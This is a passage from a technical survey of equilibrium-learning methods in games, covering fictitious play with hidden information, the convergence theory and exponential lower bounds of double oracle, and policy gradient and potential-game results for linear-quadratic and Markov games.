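Later methods remove some of these restrictions. *Best-Response Dynamics and Fictitious Play in Identical-Interest and Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Baudin and Laraki, 2021) removes the need for a single controller by having the players share an estimate of future payoffs. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026) requires neither a single controller nor a shared estimate. Its players see the state and their own rewards, but not the others' actions. Each player updates its estimate of action values fastest, its strategy more slowly,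 and its estimate of state values slowest. Play converges to an approximate equilibrium, with an error proportional to the exploration rate, in two-player zero-sum games and in identical-reward games with any number of players.

All these Markov-game results assume finitely many states and actions. Methods that learn a separate strategy for each state from actual play also require every state to be visited infinitely often. This condition fails when demand is continuous, because the probability that exactly the same level ever recurs is zero.

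### Averaging policies under hidden information

A partially observable Markov game can be treated as a one-shot game in which each player chooses a whole policy, so fictitious play applies to it in principle. But averaging two policies' action probabilities separately at each history gives the wrong result. Suppose one policy always stays in the first period and then goes left, while another stays with probability 0.1 and then goes right. If a player picks one of them with equal probability and then stays, it is probably following the first policy. The average policy should therefore go left with probability $1/1.1\approx0.91$ after staying, rather than the 0.5 that averaging at that history gives.

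Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver used the correct average in their extensive-form fictitious play of 2015. (An extensive-form game is a game tree with hidden information.) If policy $\pi_k$ has weight $\lambda_k$, the average policy is

$$\bar\pi(a\mid h)=\frac{\sum_k\lambda_k\,\rho_k(h)\,\pi_k(a\mid h)}{\sum_k\lambda_k\,\rho_k(h)},$$

where $\rho_k(h)$ is the product of the probabilities that $\pi_k$ gives to the player's own past actions in $h$. *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (2018) states the underlying lemma and explains that fictitious play keeps its zero-sum guarantee if players average in this way.

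The formula requires perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have seen or done. Without it, the average may not correspond to any single policy. Suppose a player must choose heads or tails twice and cannot remember its first choice. An equal mixture of "always heads" and "always tails" produces two matching choices every time, while a single policy that chooses each side half the time produces them only half the time. A policy that uses only the last few signals and actions can have the same problem.

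With perfect recall, extensive-form fictitious play produces the same behaviour as ordinary fictitious play over whole policies. It therefore converges in two-player zero-sum games, but not in all general-sum games. For example, it fails to converge in Shapley's game, which has only one period.

*Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024) points out that updating the average policy at every history takes a lot of computation in large games. Heinrich and Silver's *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) presents neural fictitious self-play, which learns both the best response and the average policy from samples. One network uses reinforcement learning to learn a best response to the other players' average policies. A second network approximates the player's own average policy by learning to imitate its past best responses. Theorems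 on generalised weakened fictitious play allow approximate best responses if the errors vanish over time, but training a neural network does not guarantee that they do. Karthikeyan and Pant's *DiffFP* (2025) uses the same scheme with diffusion models in zero-sum games.

Continuous outputs make the average policy harder to represent. Either firm's best response can be a deterministic function of its history. If several such policies choose different outputs after the same first signal, the firm's exact first output reveals which policy it is following. The average policy must then react to tiny differences in the firm's own past output, and a smooth network cannot reproduce those reactions. A firm could instead store every past policy and draw one before play starts, but the number of stored policies would keep growing.

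A few general-sum games with private information have convergence proofs. *On the Role of Tie-Breaking Rules in the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) covers symmetric first-price auctions, in which each bidder privately knows its own value for the item and the winner pays its bid. It proves that continuous-time fictitious play always converges to the Nash equilibrium if tied bidders receive nothing. The proof works up from the lowest value to the highest, showing that bids at each value settle once the bids at lower values have settled. *An empirical study of Fictitious Play for estimating Nash equilibria* (2026) applies the method to auctions with correlated values, but does not claim that it converges in all of them.

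## Double oracle

Like fictitious play, double oracle collects best responses. It computes each new one against an equilibrium of the game restricted to the strategies collected so far, rather than against the average of past play. It finds the equilibrium of Shapley's game, where fictitious play cycles forever, and it has a convergence theorem for general-sum games with continuous actions.

### The loop and why it ends in finite games

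McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, developed the method for a robot that must cross a mapped building while an adversary chooses where to hide sensors. There are far too many paths to list, but a shortest-path algorithm quickly finds the best path against any given mixture of sensor placements. The method uses such an algorithm as its oracle:

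1. Start with a few strategies for each player.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game, in which the players may use only the strategies collected so far.
3. For each player, find a best response to the others' equilibrium strategies among all strategies of the full game.
4. If no player gains by switching to its best response, stop. Otherwise add the best responses to the collection and return to step 2.

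When the method stops, no player can gain by switching to another strategy in the full game, so the current profile is an equilibrium of that game. In every earlier round, at least one player can gain by switching, and that player's best response must be new because no strategy already in the restricted game improves on the restricted equilibrium. Each of these rounds therefore adds at least one strategy, so the method must eventually stop if the full game has finitely many strategies.

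McMahan and colleagues proved this for two-player zero-sum games. Their argument does not use the zero-sum assumption, and Kroupa and Votroubek extend it to any number of players and general-sum payoffs. Each round is easier in the zero-sum case because linear programming solves the restricted game, and the two best-response payoffs bound the value of the full game from above and below. A general-sum game has no single value to bound, so the stopping test compares each player's own gain with the tolerance $\varepsilon$.

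In Shapley's game, player 1 wants to match player 2's action, and player 2 wants to play the successor of player 1's. If both start with action 1 and the solver picks a pure equilibrium whenever there is one, double oracle takes five rounds.

| Round | Player 1's actions | Player 2's actions | Restricted equilibrium (player 1, player 2) | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | Player 2 adds 2 |
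| 2 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | Player 1 adds 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 2 | Player 2 adds 3 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 | Player 1 adds 3 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Both mix equally | Nothing |

By round 5 the restricted game is the whole game, so the equilibrium solver has to solve the full game anyway. Double oracle saves computation only when it can stop while the restricted game is still a small part of the full game. On one of McMahan and colleagues' robot problems, with 92 possible sensor placements, double oracle took 30 rounds and 18 seconds. Solving the full linear program took 8,713 seconds, partly because the computer ran low on memory.

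The solver needs every player's payoffs, so double oracle is not an uncoupled rule and Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem does not apply to it.

### Continuous strategy sets

In a continuous game the strategies never run out, so the counting argument fails. Suppose two players each choose a number in $[0,1]$ and receive

$$u_i=-\Big(x_i-\frac{x_{-i}}{2}-\frac14\Big)^2.$$

Each player's best response is half the other's number plus a quarter, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose $1/2$. If both start with only the number 0, the best response is $1/4$. In the restricted game with 0 and $1/4$, choosing $1/4$ is better whatever the other player does, so both choose it. The best response to $1/4$ is $3/8$, and so on.

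| Round | Restricted equilibrium (both players) | Best response | Each player's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0.0156 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 7/16 | 0.0039 |
| 4 | 7/16 | 15/32 | 0.00098 |

In each round, the distance to $1/2$ halves and the regret falls by a factor of four. The method stops in round 4 with a tolerance of 0.001, but it never stops with a tolerance of zero because it never adds exactly $1/2$.

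Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020), in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games*, proved that the method converges in this sense in every two-player zero-sum continuous game. Kroupa and Votroubek then proved it for any number of players and general-sum payoffs. Let $p^1,p^2,\dots$ be the restricted equilibria that the method finds in a continuous game. Their theorem has two parts:

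- With $\varepsilon=0$, if the method stops, its last profile is a Nash equilibrium. If it never stops, every accumulation point of $p^1,p^2,\dots$ is a Nash equilibrium.
- With $\varepsilon>0$, the method stops after finitely many steps at an ε-Nash equilibrium.

The proof uses compactness instead of a counting argument. Here $U_i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff, and $x_i^{j+1}$ is the best response that the oracle finds to $p^j$. Any accumulation point $p^*$ is the limit of some subsequence of profiles. Because the strategy sets are compact, we can choose the subsequence so that each player's best responses also converge, with limit $x_i'$.

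Consider any strategy $x$ that the method adds at some point. From then on $x$ belongs to every restricted game, so player $i$ cannot gain by switching from $p^j$ to $x$. In the limit,

$$U_i(p^*)\ge U_i(x,p^*_{-i}).$$

Since payoffs are continuous, the inequality also holds for limits of added strategies, including $x_i'$. Now let $x$ be any strategy in the full game, whether or not the method ever adds it. The oracle's answer is at least as good as $x$ in every round, and therefore also in the limit. Together these facts give

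$$U_i(p^*)\ge U_i(x_i',p^*_{-i})\ge U_i(x,p^*_{-i}),$$

so no player can gain by deviating from $p^*$. The regret in round $j$ is $U_i(x_i^{j+1},p^j_{-i})-U_i(p^j)$, which tends to zero along the subsequence. With a positive tolerance the method must therefore stop.

Every subsequence contains a further subsequence to which this argument applies, so regret tends to zero along the whole sequence. The profiles themselves may not converge. Adam and colleagues take a game on $[0,1]$ in which the method runs forever and give player 1 a second copy of its strategies on $[2,3]$, with the same payoffs. The oracle can then alternate between the copies forever, so the profiles never converge. Kroupa and Votroubek never observed this in their test games. Regret also does not always fall from one round to the next, even in finite games.

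### Why the theorem uses Wasserstein distance

To say that mixed strategies converge, one needs a distance between them. Kroupa and Votroubek use the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If $\rho(x,y)$ is the distance between two pure strategies, then

$$d_W(p,q)=\inf_\mu\int\rho(x,y)\,d\mu(x,y),$$

where $\mu$ ranges over all joint distributions with marginals $p$ and $q$. Each $\mu$ is a plan for moving probability from $p$ to $q$, and $d_W$ is the smallest average distance that any plan requires. Between two pure strategies it is simply $\rho(x,y)$.

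In the example above, the Wasserstein distance from play to equilibrium is $1/2$, $1/4$, $1/8$ and $1/16$ in the first four rounds. The total variation distance is 1 in every round, because it is 1 between any two different pure strategies, even ones as close as $7/16$ and $1/2$. The profiles in the example are also at total variation distance 1 from each other, so they have no convergent subsequence in that distance, and the compactness proof would fail at its first step.

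On a compact strategy set, convergence in Wasserstein distance is equivalent to weak convergence, so the compactness and continuity used in Glicksberg's theorem also hold under this distance. The method produces only mixed strategies on finitely many points, so a small linear program can compute the distance by finding the optimal transport plan. Kroupa and Votroubek use the distance between successive profiles as one check on convergence.

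### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires compact strategy sets, continuous payoffs, globally best responses and exact equilibria of the restricted games.

Without compactness, double oracle can keep adding strategies that don't get close to earlier ones. In the earlier game where the larger whole number wins the prize, suppose both players start at 0 and the oracle always returns the smallest winning number. The players then move to 1, 2 and so on, and each player's regret stays at $1/2$ forever.

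A discontinuous payoff can cause the same failure on a compact set. Let the players choose from $[0,1]$ under the same rule, except that 1 loses to every other number. The oracle can answer $x$ with the midpoint between $x$ and 1, which, starting from 0, gives $1/2$, $3/4$ and so on. The profiles now converge to both players choosing 1, which is not an equilibrium because either player could win the whole prize by choosing any other number.

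The oracle must search the whole strategy set. If a player's payoff has a low peak near its current strategy and a higher one far away, a local search may find only the low peak. The method would then find no gain and stop at a profile with large regret. Kroupa and Votroubek use global optimisation for most games with polynomial payoffs. For some other games they use a local solver, which worked well in their tests but does not satisfy the theorem's assumption.

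Finding an exact equilibrium of the restricted game is PPAD-complete in general. Kroupa and Votroubek report that the general-sum solvers in the software library Gambit sometimes returned nothing or did not terminate.

### How many rounds it takes

The theorem gives no convergence rate, and Adam and colleagues list finding one as an open problem. But a short argument gives a crude bound if payoffs are Lipschitz, meaning that moving a player's own strategy by a distance $\delta$ changes its payoff by at most $L\delta$. The player's existing strategies gain it nothing, so a new strategy that gains it more than $\varepsilon$ must be more than $\varepsilon/L$ away from all of them.

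The interval $[0,1]$ contains at most $1+L/\varepsilon$ points that far apart, so with $n$ players the method stops within $1+nL/\varepsilon$ rounds. In the example above, $L=1.5$, so the bound for a tolerance of 0.001 is 3,001 rounds, although the method took only four. With strategies in a $d$-dimensional cube, the bound grows like $(L/\varepsilon)^d$.

The same argument shows that the method tolerates bounded errors. Suppose the oracle's responses fall short of the best payoff by at most $\varepsilon_1$ and no player can gain more than $\varepsilon_2$ within the restricted game. If the stopping rule is that the gains found are at most $\varepsilon+\varepsilon_2$, the method still terminates, and the true regret is at most $\varepsilon+\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$. *Can Reinforcement Learning Solve Asymmetric Combinatorial-Continuous Zero-Sum Games?* (2025) also analyses approximate best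 responses, in zero-sum games that combine a combinatorial strategy set with a continuous one. Such results require a known bound on the oracle's error, which reinforcement learning does not normally provide.

The method is often fast in small continuous games. Kroupa and Votroubek generated 100 five-player zero-sum games with polynomial payoffs and strategies in $[-1,1]$, and reached $\varepsilon=0.01$ after about five rounds on average. In separate tests on general-sum polynomial games, the running time did not depend strongly on the number of players, which they attribute to equilibria that use few strategies. They say that harder test games are needed to assess how the method scales.

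The starting strategies can also affect how fast the method converges. Adam and colleagues tested a game in which two armies divide their forces among three battlefields. The method converged much faster when each army started with the three strategies that put all its forces on one battlefield than it did from a random start. With those three starting strategies, the best responses stayed on a regular grid.

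### A game that reveals one strategy at a time

*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) shows that double oracle can be extremely slow even if the oracle and equilibrium solver are exact and their running time is ignored. In the paper's bigger-number game, two players each choose a whole number from 0 to $N-1$. The player with the larger number wins 1 point from the other, or 2 points if the numbers differ by exactly one. If the numbers are equal, neither player scores. In the only equilibrium, both players choose $N-1$.

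If both players start with 0, the best response is 1, because it wins 2 points and any larger number wins only 1. In the restricted game with 0 and 1, both players choose 1, and the best response is then 2. The method has to add all the numbers one by one, and each player's regret stays at 2 until the last one. Starting elsewhere does not help much, because the highest number in play can rise by at most one per round, and two random starting numbers are both in the lower half about a quarter of the time.

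This is not alarming in a one-shot game, since $N$ rounds is no more than the number of strategies. But a POMG can encode a huge bigger-number game in a few states. Suppose $N=2^k$ and each player announces its number in binary, one digit per period, most significant digit first. Neither player observes the other's digits, so a deterministic policy is a string of $k$ binary digits, and there are $2^k$ such policies.

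The state only has to record how the two numbers compare so far, which takes three states per digit: equal so far, player 1 possibly ahead by exactly one, and player 2 possibly ahead by exactly one. If player 1 announces a 1 and player 2 a 0 at the first digit where they differ, player 1 has the larger number. Its lead is exactly one only if its remaining digits are all 0 and player 2's are all 1, as with 1000 and 0111 (8 and 7). The game ends once a tie and a lead of one are both impossible, because the score is then known. With 20 digits, the game has about 60 states, but double oracle starting from 0 needs more than a million rounds.

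A continuous version of the game shows that the Lipschitz bound above is nearly the best possible. Each player chooses a point in $[0,1]$, player 1 receives $f(N(x_1-x_2))$, and player 2 receives the negative of that. The function $f$ is odd. It rises from $f(0)=0$ to $f(1)=2$, falls to $f(2)=1$ and stays at 1 from there. Starting from 0, the method moves up in steps of $1/N$ and takes $N+1$ rounds. The Lipschitz constant is $2N$, so for a tolerance just under 2 the bound is about $2N+1$ rounds.

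Both games contain a long sequence of strategies in which the larger one wins. *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (Assos, Attias et al., 2023) measures this pattern with the fat-threshold dimension. Roughly, this is the largest $m$ for which the players have strategies $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and $b_1,\dots,b_m$ such that the payoff of $(a_i,b_j)$ exceeds some level by at least $\varepsilon$ when $i\le j$, and is at or below that level otherwise. The whole-number game contains such sequences of every length, so its dimension is infinite.

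Assos and colleagues study a variant of double oracle in which the players take turns adding strategies. They bound the number of best responses it needs in a two-player zero-sum game when the dimension is finite, even without compact strategy sets or continuous payoffs. The bound is exponential in the dimension. For general-sum games, their method finds only an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

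### Which lower bounds depend on tie-breaking

A restricted game can have several equilibria, and a player can have several best responses. The bigger-number game has neither kind of tie. Zhang and Sandholm's other examples have a simpler structure, but some of them assume that ties are broken in the way that makes the method run longest. The table marks this assumption as "worst case", and its last column gives the accuracy that the method needs exponentially many rounds to reach.

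| Game | Players see the state? | Starting policies | Restricted equilibria | Best responses | Holds for $\varepsilon$ below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String guessing, zero-sum | Yes | Any | Any | Any | Order $2^{-k}$ |
| Bigger number, zero-sum | No | Random | Unique | Unique | A constant |
| Bigger number without the bonus, zero-sum | Yes | Random | Unique | Worst case | A constant |
| Incrementing game, general-sum | No | Worst case | Worst case | Any | Order $1/k$ |
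| Game tree with $k$ separate contests, zero-sum | Yes | Worst case | Worst case | Worst case | Order $1/k$ |

In the string-guessing game, one player wins by guessing the other's $k$ digits. Every equilibrium mixes over exponentially many strings, so double oracle needs exponentially many rounds to solve the game exactly. It reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium in order $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. Each of the other games has an equilibrium that uses only one or two policies per player, but double oracle still takes exponentially long to get close to any equilibrium.

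Without the 2-point bonus, the first differing digit decides the winner of the bigger-number game, so letting the players see the state doesn't make the game easier. Every larger number is then a best response. Double oracle would finish almost at once if its oracle returned the largest, so the lower bound depends on an oracle that returns the smallest best response.

The general-sum example is the incrementing game, in which each player chooses a number. A player who chooses one more than the other gains $\alpha$, and the other loses a larger amount $\beta$. Both score zero if their numbers are equal, and both lose something for any other pair. If the restricted game contains the numbers 0 to $t$ for both players, then $(t,t)$ is an equilibrium of it and $t+1$ is the best response. A solver that always picks this equilibrium adds one number per round. The restricted game may have other equilibria,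 so this is formally a worst-case choice, but it is a natural one because $(t,t)$ gives the players the highest total payoff of any equilibrium. Zhang and Sandholm encode $2^k$ numbers in a game tree whose size is polynomial in $k$.

One possible remedy is to add a best response only if it improves the player's payoff by at least a fixed amount. Zhang and Sandholm find that this invalidates only the last lower bound in the table, which relies on adding policies that gain nothing. It remains open whether double oracle can take exponentially long on game trees without worst-case choices. The lower bounds are for specially built games, and Zhang and Sandholm note that tens or hundreds of rounds have been enough for strong play in very large games.

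### Variants that mix at every decision

Ordinary double oracle treats each policy as a single unit. If one stored policy plays well after one signal and another plays well after a different signal, the restricted game has no policy that combines them. *XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) removes this limit for two-player zero-sum games with finitely many histories. Its method, extensive-form double oracle (XDO), lets a player use, at each of its private histories, any action that some stored policy takes there. Bošanský and colleagues introduced a related method in 2014 that adds sequences of actions.

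A best response that improves on the restricted equilibrium must now use a new action at some history. The number of rounds is therefore at most the number of both players' private histories combined. The bound for ordinary double oracle is the number of deterministic policies, which grows exponentially with the number of histories. If chance selects one of ten identical games in which each player has three actions and one player wants to match the other, XDO finishes in 6 rounds, while the best known bound for the ordinary method is 118,098 rounds. In Leduc poker, a small test game, XDO was less exploitable after 7 rounds than the ordinary method after 150.

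The number of histories can be exponential in the number of states. In the bigger-number game with $k$ digits, a player who remembers its own digits has $2^k-1$ histories at which it must choose, so XDO's general bound is also exponential in $k$. The counting argument does not rely on zero-sum payoffs, but the methods XDO uses to solve its restricted games do. One such method is counterfactual regret minimisation, a no-regret method for game trees.

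An algorithm can finish in few rounds and still need many samples. Tang, Dinh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* that XDO halves the error it allows in the restricted game each time it expands that game. After 30 expansions, the allowed error is about a billionth of the original. The total number of samples can therefore be exponential in the number of histories. Their Periodic Double Oracle computes new best responses at fixed intervals, which makes the total polynomial in the number of histories. *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) proposes further variants with polynomial bounds.

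Online double oracle runs multiplicative weights while the set of strategies grows, instead of solving each restricted game separately. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, its NashConv after $T$ learning rounds is of order $\sqrt{K\ln K/T}$, where $K$ is the larger of the two players' final numbers of strategies. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) improves this to $\sqrt{K/T}$ by giving each new strategy the weight it would have earned had it been available from the start. This rate covers only deviations to strategies already discovered. It also assumes that the total penalty for adding strategies grows at most linearly with $K$, which is supported by experiments but not proved in general. In the bigger-number game, $K$ grows to order $2^k$, so under either rate the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given NashConv is still exponential in $k$.

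McAleer and colleagues also built a neural version of XDO that works with continuous actions. It did better than policy-space response oracles in their experiments on a multi-step continuous-action game, but they state that neither method has a known convergence guarantee in such games.

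## Policy gradient methods in games with continuous states and actions

Double oracle needs a best response over a player's whole strategy set, which nobody can compute for most continuous games. In policy gradient methods, each player instead describes its policy by adjustable parameters, such as neural network weights, and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that improves its own payoff fastest. The player never has to list its actions or maximise over them, so these methods apply directly to continuous actions. Whether the steps lead to an equilibrium depends on how the players' payoffs interact.

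### Gradient play near an equilibrium

Much of this literature uses costs, which players minimise, instead of rewards. Let player $i$ have parameters $x_i$ and cost $f_i$. In simultaneous gradient play, all players update at once by

$$x_i\leftarrow x_i-\eta\,\nabla_{x_i}f_i(x_1,\dots,x_n),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. In a Markov game, $f_i$ is the expected cost of the policies with these parameters, and players usually estimate the gradient from sampled play.

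Suppose two players choose numbers $x$ and $y$ and pay

$$f_1=\frac{x^2}{2}+2xy,\qquad f_2=\frac{y^2}{2}+2xy.$$

The best responses are $x=-2y$ and $y=-2x$, so the only equilibrium is $(0,0)$. The gradients are $x+2y$ and $y+2x$, and with small steps play follows

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\end{pmatrix}=-\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has eigenvalues 3 and −1, so the sum $x+y$ shrinks like $e^{-3t}$ while the difference $x-y$ grows like $e^{t}$. Starting from $(0.01,0)$ with a step size of 0.1, the players reach about $(0.59,-0.59)$ after 50 updates. They converge to the equilibrium only if they start with exactly $x=y$.

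Each player's cost is convex in its own number, so either player would converge if the other's number stayed fixed. Play moves away from the equilibrium because each player reacts too strongly to the other, as in Hart and Mas-Colell's example with the disc. In a two-player zero-sum game, the off-diagonal entries have opposite signs because one player's gain is the other's loss. Changing the lower 2 to −2 gives the eigenvalues $1\pm2i$, whose real parts are positive, so play spirals in to the equilibrium.

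### Linear-quadratic games

Linear-quadratic games have a continuous state and continuous actions but are simple enough to analyse. The state is a vector $z_t$ that moves by

$$z_{t+1}=Az_t+\sum_i B_iu_{i,t},$$

where $u_{i,t}$ is player $i$'s action. Player $i$ pays $z_t^\top Q_iz_t+u_{i,t}^\top R_iu_{i,t}$ in each period. All players see the state and use linear policies $u_{i,t}=-K_iz_t$, so the entries of the matrix $K_i$ are the policy's parameters. With a single player, policy gradient reaches the optimum even though the cost is not convex in $K$.

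Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, showed that the single-agent convergence guarantee does not carry over to several players. A policy profile at which every player's gradient is zero is still a Nash equilibrium in these games, provided that the initial state varies in every direction. This is because, when the other players' policies are fixed, each player faces a single-agent problem in which a zero gradient implies an optimal policy.

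But an equilibrium can be a saddle of the dynamics, like the origin in the example above. Play then converges to it only from a lower-dimensional surface of starting points, which a random start misses with probability one. This holds however close to the equilibrium the players start and however small their steps are. Unbiased gradient estimates do not help, because the average update is the same.

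Mazumdar and colleagues looked for such saddles among two-player games with a two-dimensional state and one-dimensional actions. For each setting of the cost and control parameters, they drew 1,000 matrices $A$ with entries uniform between 0 and 1, computed an equilibrium and checked the eigenvalues there. The share of games with a saddle ranged from zero to about 25%, depending on the setting. In one game with a saddle, the eigenvalues were 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06. When the players started within 0.25 of its equilibrium, they moved away and settled into a cycle. Their time-averaged policies did not approach the equilibrium either, unlike those in matching pennies.

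These failures come from gradient play, not from the games. Mazumdar and colleagues found the equilibria by solving coupled Riccati equations, the matrix equations that optimal linear policies satisfy. *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Guan, Salizzoni and colleagues, 2024) proposes policy iteration instead of gradient steps. In its numerical experiments, policy iteration converged much faster than several gradient methods and depended less on the initial policies.

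In two-player zero-sum linear-quadratic games, some policy gradient methods are guaranteed to converge globally to the Nash equilibrium. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) proved this in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* for methods that solve one player's problem in an inner loop before each step of the other player. The error shrinks at a sublinear rate at first and geometrically near the equilibrium.

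### Noise, short horizons and weak control

Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium in N-player General-sum LQ Games*, later proved convergence for some general-sum linear-quadratic games. They add Gaussian noise to the state, fix a horizon of $T$ periods, let each policy vary with the period, and assume that the equilibrium equations have a unique solution. Each player uses the natural policy gradient, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the state covariance. Under one further condition, the policies converge to the equilibrium from the given start, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ within order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ iterations. The error is the extra cost of each player's policy when the opponents play the equilibrium, summed over players.

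The further condition is

$$\frac{\sigma^5}{\|\Sigma^*\|}>20\,(N-1)^2\,T^2d\;\frac{b^4(C+\psi)^4}{q^2r^2}\left(\frac{\bar\rho^{\,2T}-1}{\bar\rho^{\,2}-1}\right)^2.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the smallest variance of the noise or the initial state in any direction, $\Sigma^*$ is the sum of the state's covariances at equilibrium, $N$ is the number of players and $d$ is the dimension of the state. The number $b$ bounds any player's control over the state, $C$ is the largest equilibrium cost, $\psi$ measures how poor the initial policies are, $q$ and $r$ are the smallest cost weights, and $\bar\rho$ bounds the growth of the state in one period.

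If the noise and the initial variance both double, then $\sigma$, $\Sigma^*$, $C$ and $\psi$ double too, and both sides of the condition's inequality grow by a factor of 16. Increasing both together therefore never makes a game meet the condition if it did not already. This seems to conflict with Hambly and colleagues' reading of the condition as a minimum level of noise needed to smooth the costs and help players out of traps. The exact natural-gradient step also contains no noise term, because dividing by the covariance cancels it, so players who compute that step exactly go through the same policies with or without noise. Noise does affect the ordinary gradient, and it helps players who must estimate gradients from samples.

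The condition mainly requires a short horizon and weak control. Hambly and colleagues give a two-player example with two periods, where the state shrinks to at most 15% of its size each period if nobody acts, and no entry of the control matrices exceeds 0.05 in absolute value. The condition also holds in large populations if each player's influence falls like $1/N$. Checking it exactly requires knowing the equilibrium, which enters through $C$ and $\Sigma^*$. The condition is far from necessary, since the method also converged in experiments that violated it, including finite-horizon versions of Mazumdar and colleagues' games with suitable starting points and step sizes.

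Restricting what each player observes can also help. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) studies independent gradient descent when each player's policy depends only on that player's state. Etesami (2026) reports in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* that this method converges geometrically to an exact or approximate equilibrium, depending on how symmetric the players' interactions are.

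### Potential games

In a potential game, each player's gradient equals the gradient of one shared function with respect to that player's parameters. Gradient play therefore increases that function (or decreases it, if players minimize costs) and cannot cycle if the steps are small enough.

The opening example is a potential game with $\Phi=x^2/2+y^2/2+2xy$. The origin is a saddle of $\Phi$, and if $x$ and $y$ are unbounded, play descends forever. If both must lie in $[-1,1]$, play stops at $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$. Both points are equilibria of the bounded game, because a player facing −1 would prefer to choose 2, and 1 is the closest allowed value. A potential therefore does not make every equilibrium attractive, but when strategies are bounded, it guarantees a point where play can stop.

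Stopping at a zero gradient is enough only if such points are equilibria. In a finite Markov game where every state can occur, they are, because of a property called gradient dominance, which Giannou and colleagues state as

$$V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi)\le \mathcal C\max_{\bar\pi_i}\big\langle\nabla_iV_i(\pi),\,\bar\pi_i-\pi_i\big\rangle.$$

The left side is the gain from any deviation, and the right side is $\mathcal C$ times the largest first-order gain. The constant $\mathcal C$ reflects how much more often play reaches a state under one profile than under another, and it can grow with the number of states.

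A continuous state need not make this ratio infinite. If the two firms start with uniform demand, the density of demand stays between 0.5 and 1.5 in every period, so no profile visits any range of demand more than three times as often as another profile does. A policy on a continuum of states also needs a parametric form, which creates a harder problem. A zero gradient in the parameters rules out small improvements within that form, but a better policy may still exist outside it or farther away within it. In non-concave games, the points with zero first-order gain can also form the loops that make every continuous learning rule fail.

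In addition to the rates that Leonardos and colleagues proved, Etesami's survey lists an improvement to order $1/\varepsilon$ iterations when players evaluate policies exactly and the best action beats the others by a clear margin. Etesami's own bounds avoid the constant $\mathcal C$. When players hold their policies fixed while collecting samples, the average regret of the profiles falls like $T^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. When they update after every step, it falls like $T^{-2/15}$, so halving it takes about 180 times as many steps. Both bounds also contain fixed error terms, one of which grows with a single player's influence on the transitions.

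Barakat and colleagues extend the theory to general-utility Markov games, in which a player's payoff can be any suitably concave function of how often each state and action occurs. This covers goals such as imitation or exploration that are not sums of rewards. Zero-gradient points are still Nash equilibria, even if the game has no potential function. If it has one, gradient ascent with exact gradients finds an ε-Nash equilibrium in order $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations, while players learning from ordinary play need order $1/\varepsilon^5$ samples. All of these results assume finite states and actions.

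### Testing for a potential

A potential is a strong requirement, and checking each state separately does not show whether the whole game has one. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma with states in which the rewards are the same in every state and form a potential game, but the overall game has no potential. Leonardos and colleagues build a game that has a potential even though its first state does not. The next state gives each player the other's earlier reward, scaled up to cancel discounting, so both players receive the same total.

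*Gradient play in stochastic games* also gives a test for whether a game is a potential game. If the players change their policies one at a time until all are back to their original policies, the mover's changes in value must sum to zero over every such loop. Suppose both firms start with policies of producing nothing. Firm 1 raises today's output to 1, firm 2 raises tomorrow's to 1, then firm 1 returns to zero, followed by firm 2. Firm 1's gain and loss cancel, but firm 2's sum to $-\gamma/24$, because firm 1's output today affects tomorrow's demand. The same effect ruled out a potential earlier.

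One loop can rule out a potential, but confirming one this way would require checking every loop. Some classes of games allow a direct check. *Towards An Analytical Framework for Dynamic Potential Games* (2023) uses a system of ordinary differential equations to characterise which continuous-time linear-quadratic games are potential games. A simple sufficient condition is that the game has a potential at every state and no player can influence the transitions, but players then have no reason to plan ahead. Etesami reports that potentials are rare in linear-quadratic games when players react to the full state, and more common when each player has its own dynamics. Jordan and Kamgarpour's potential games with hidden states rely on the same kind of separation between players.

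### A potential for continuous states and actions

Mguni, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Games with Potentials*, treat continuous states and actions directly and let players influence the transitions. They require a function $\phi(s,a)$ with two properties. When one player changes its action, its reward changes by as much as $\phi$. When the state changes and the actions stay the same, every player's reward changes by as much as $\phi$. Together these conditions mean that

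$$r_i(s,a)=\phi(s,a)+h_i(a_{-i}),$$

so each player receives a common reward plus a term that depends only on the others' actions.

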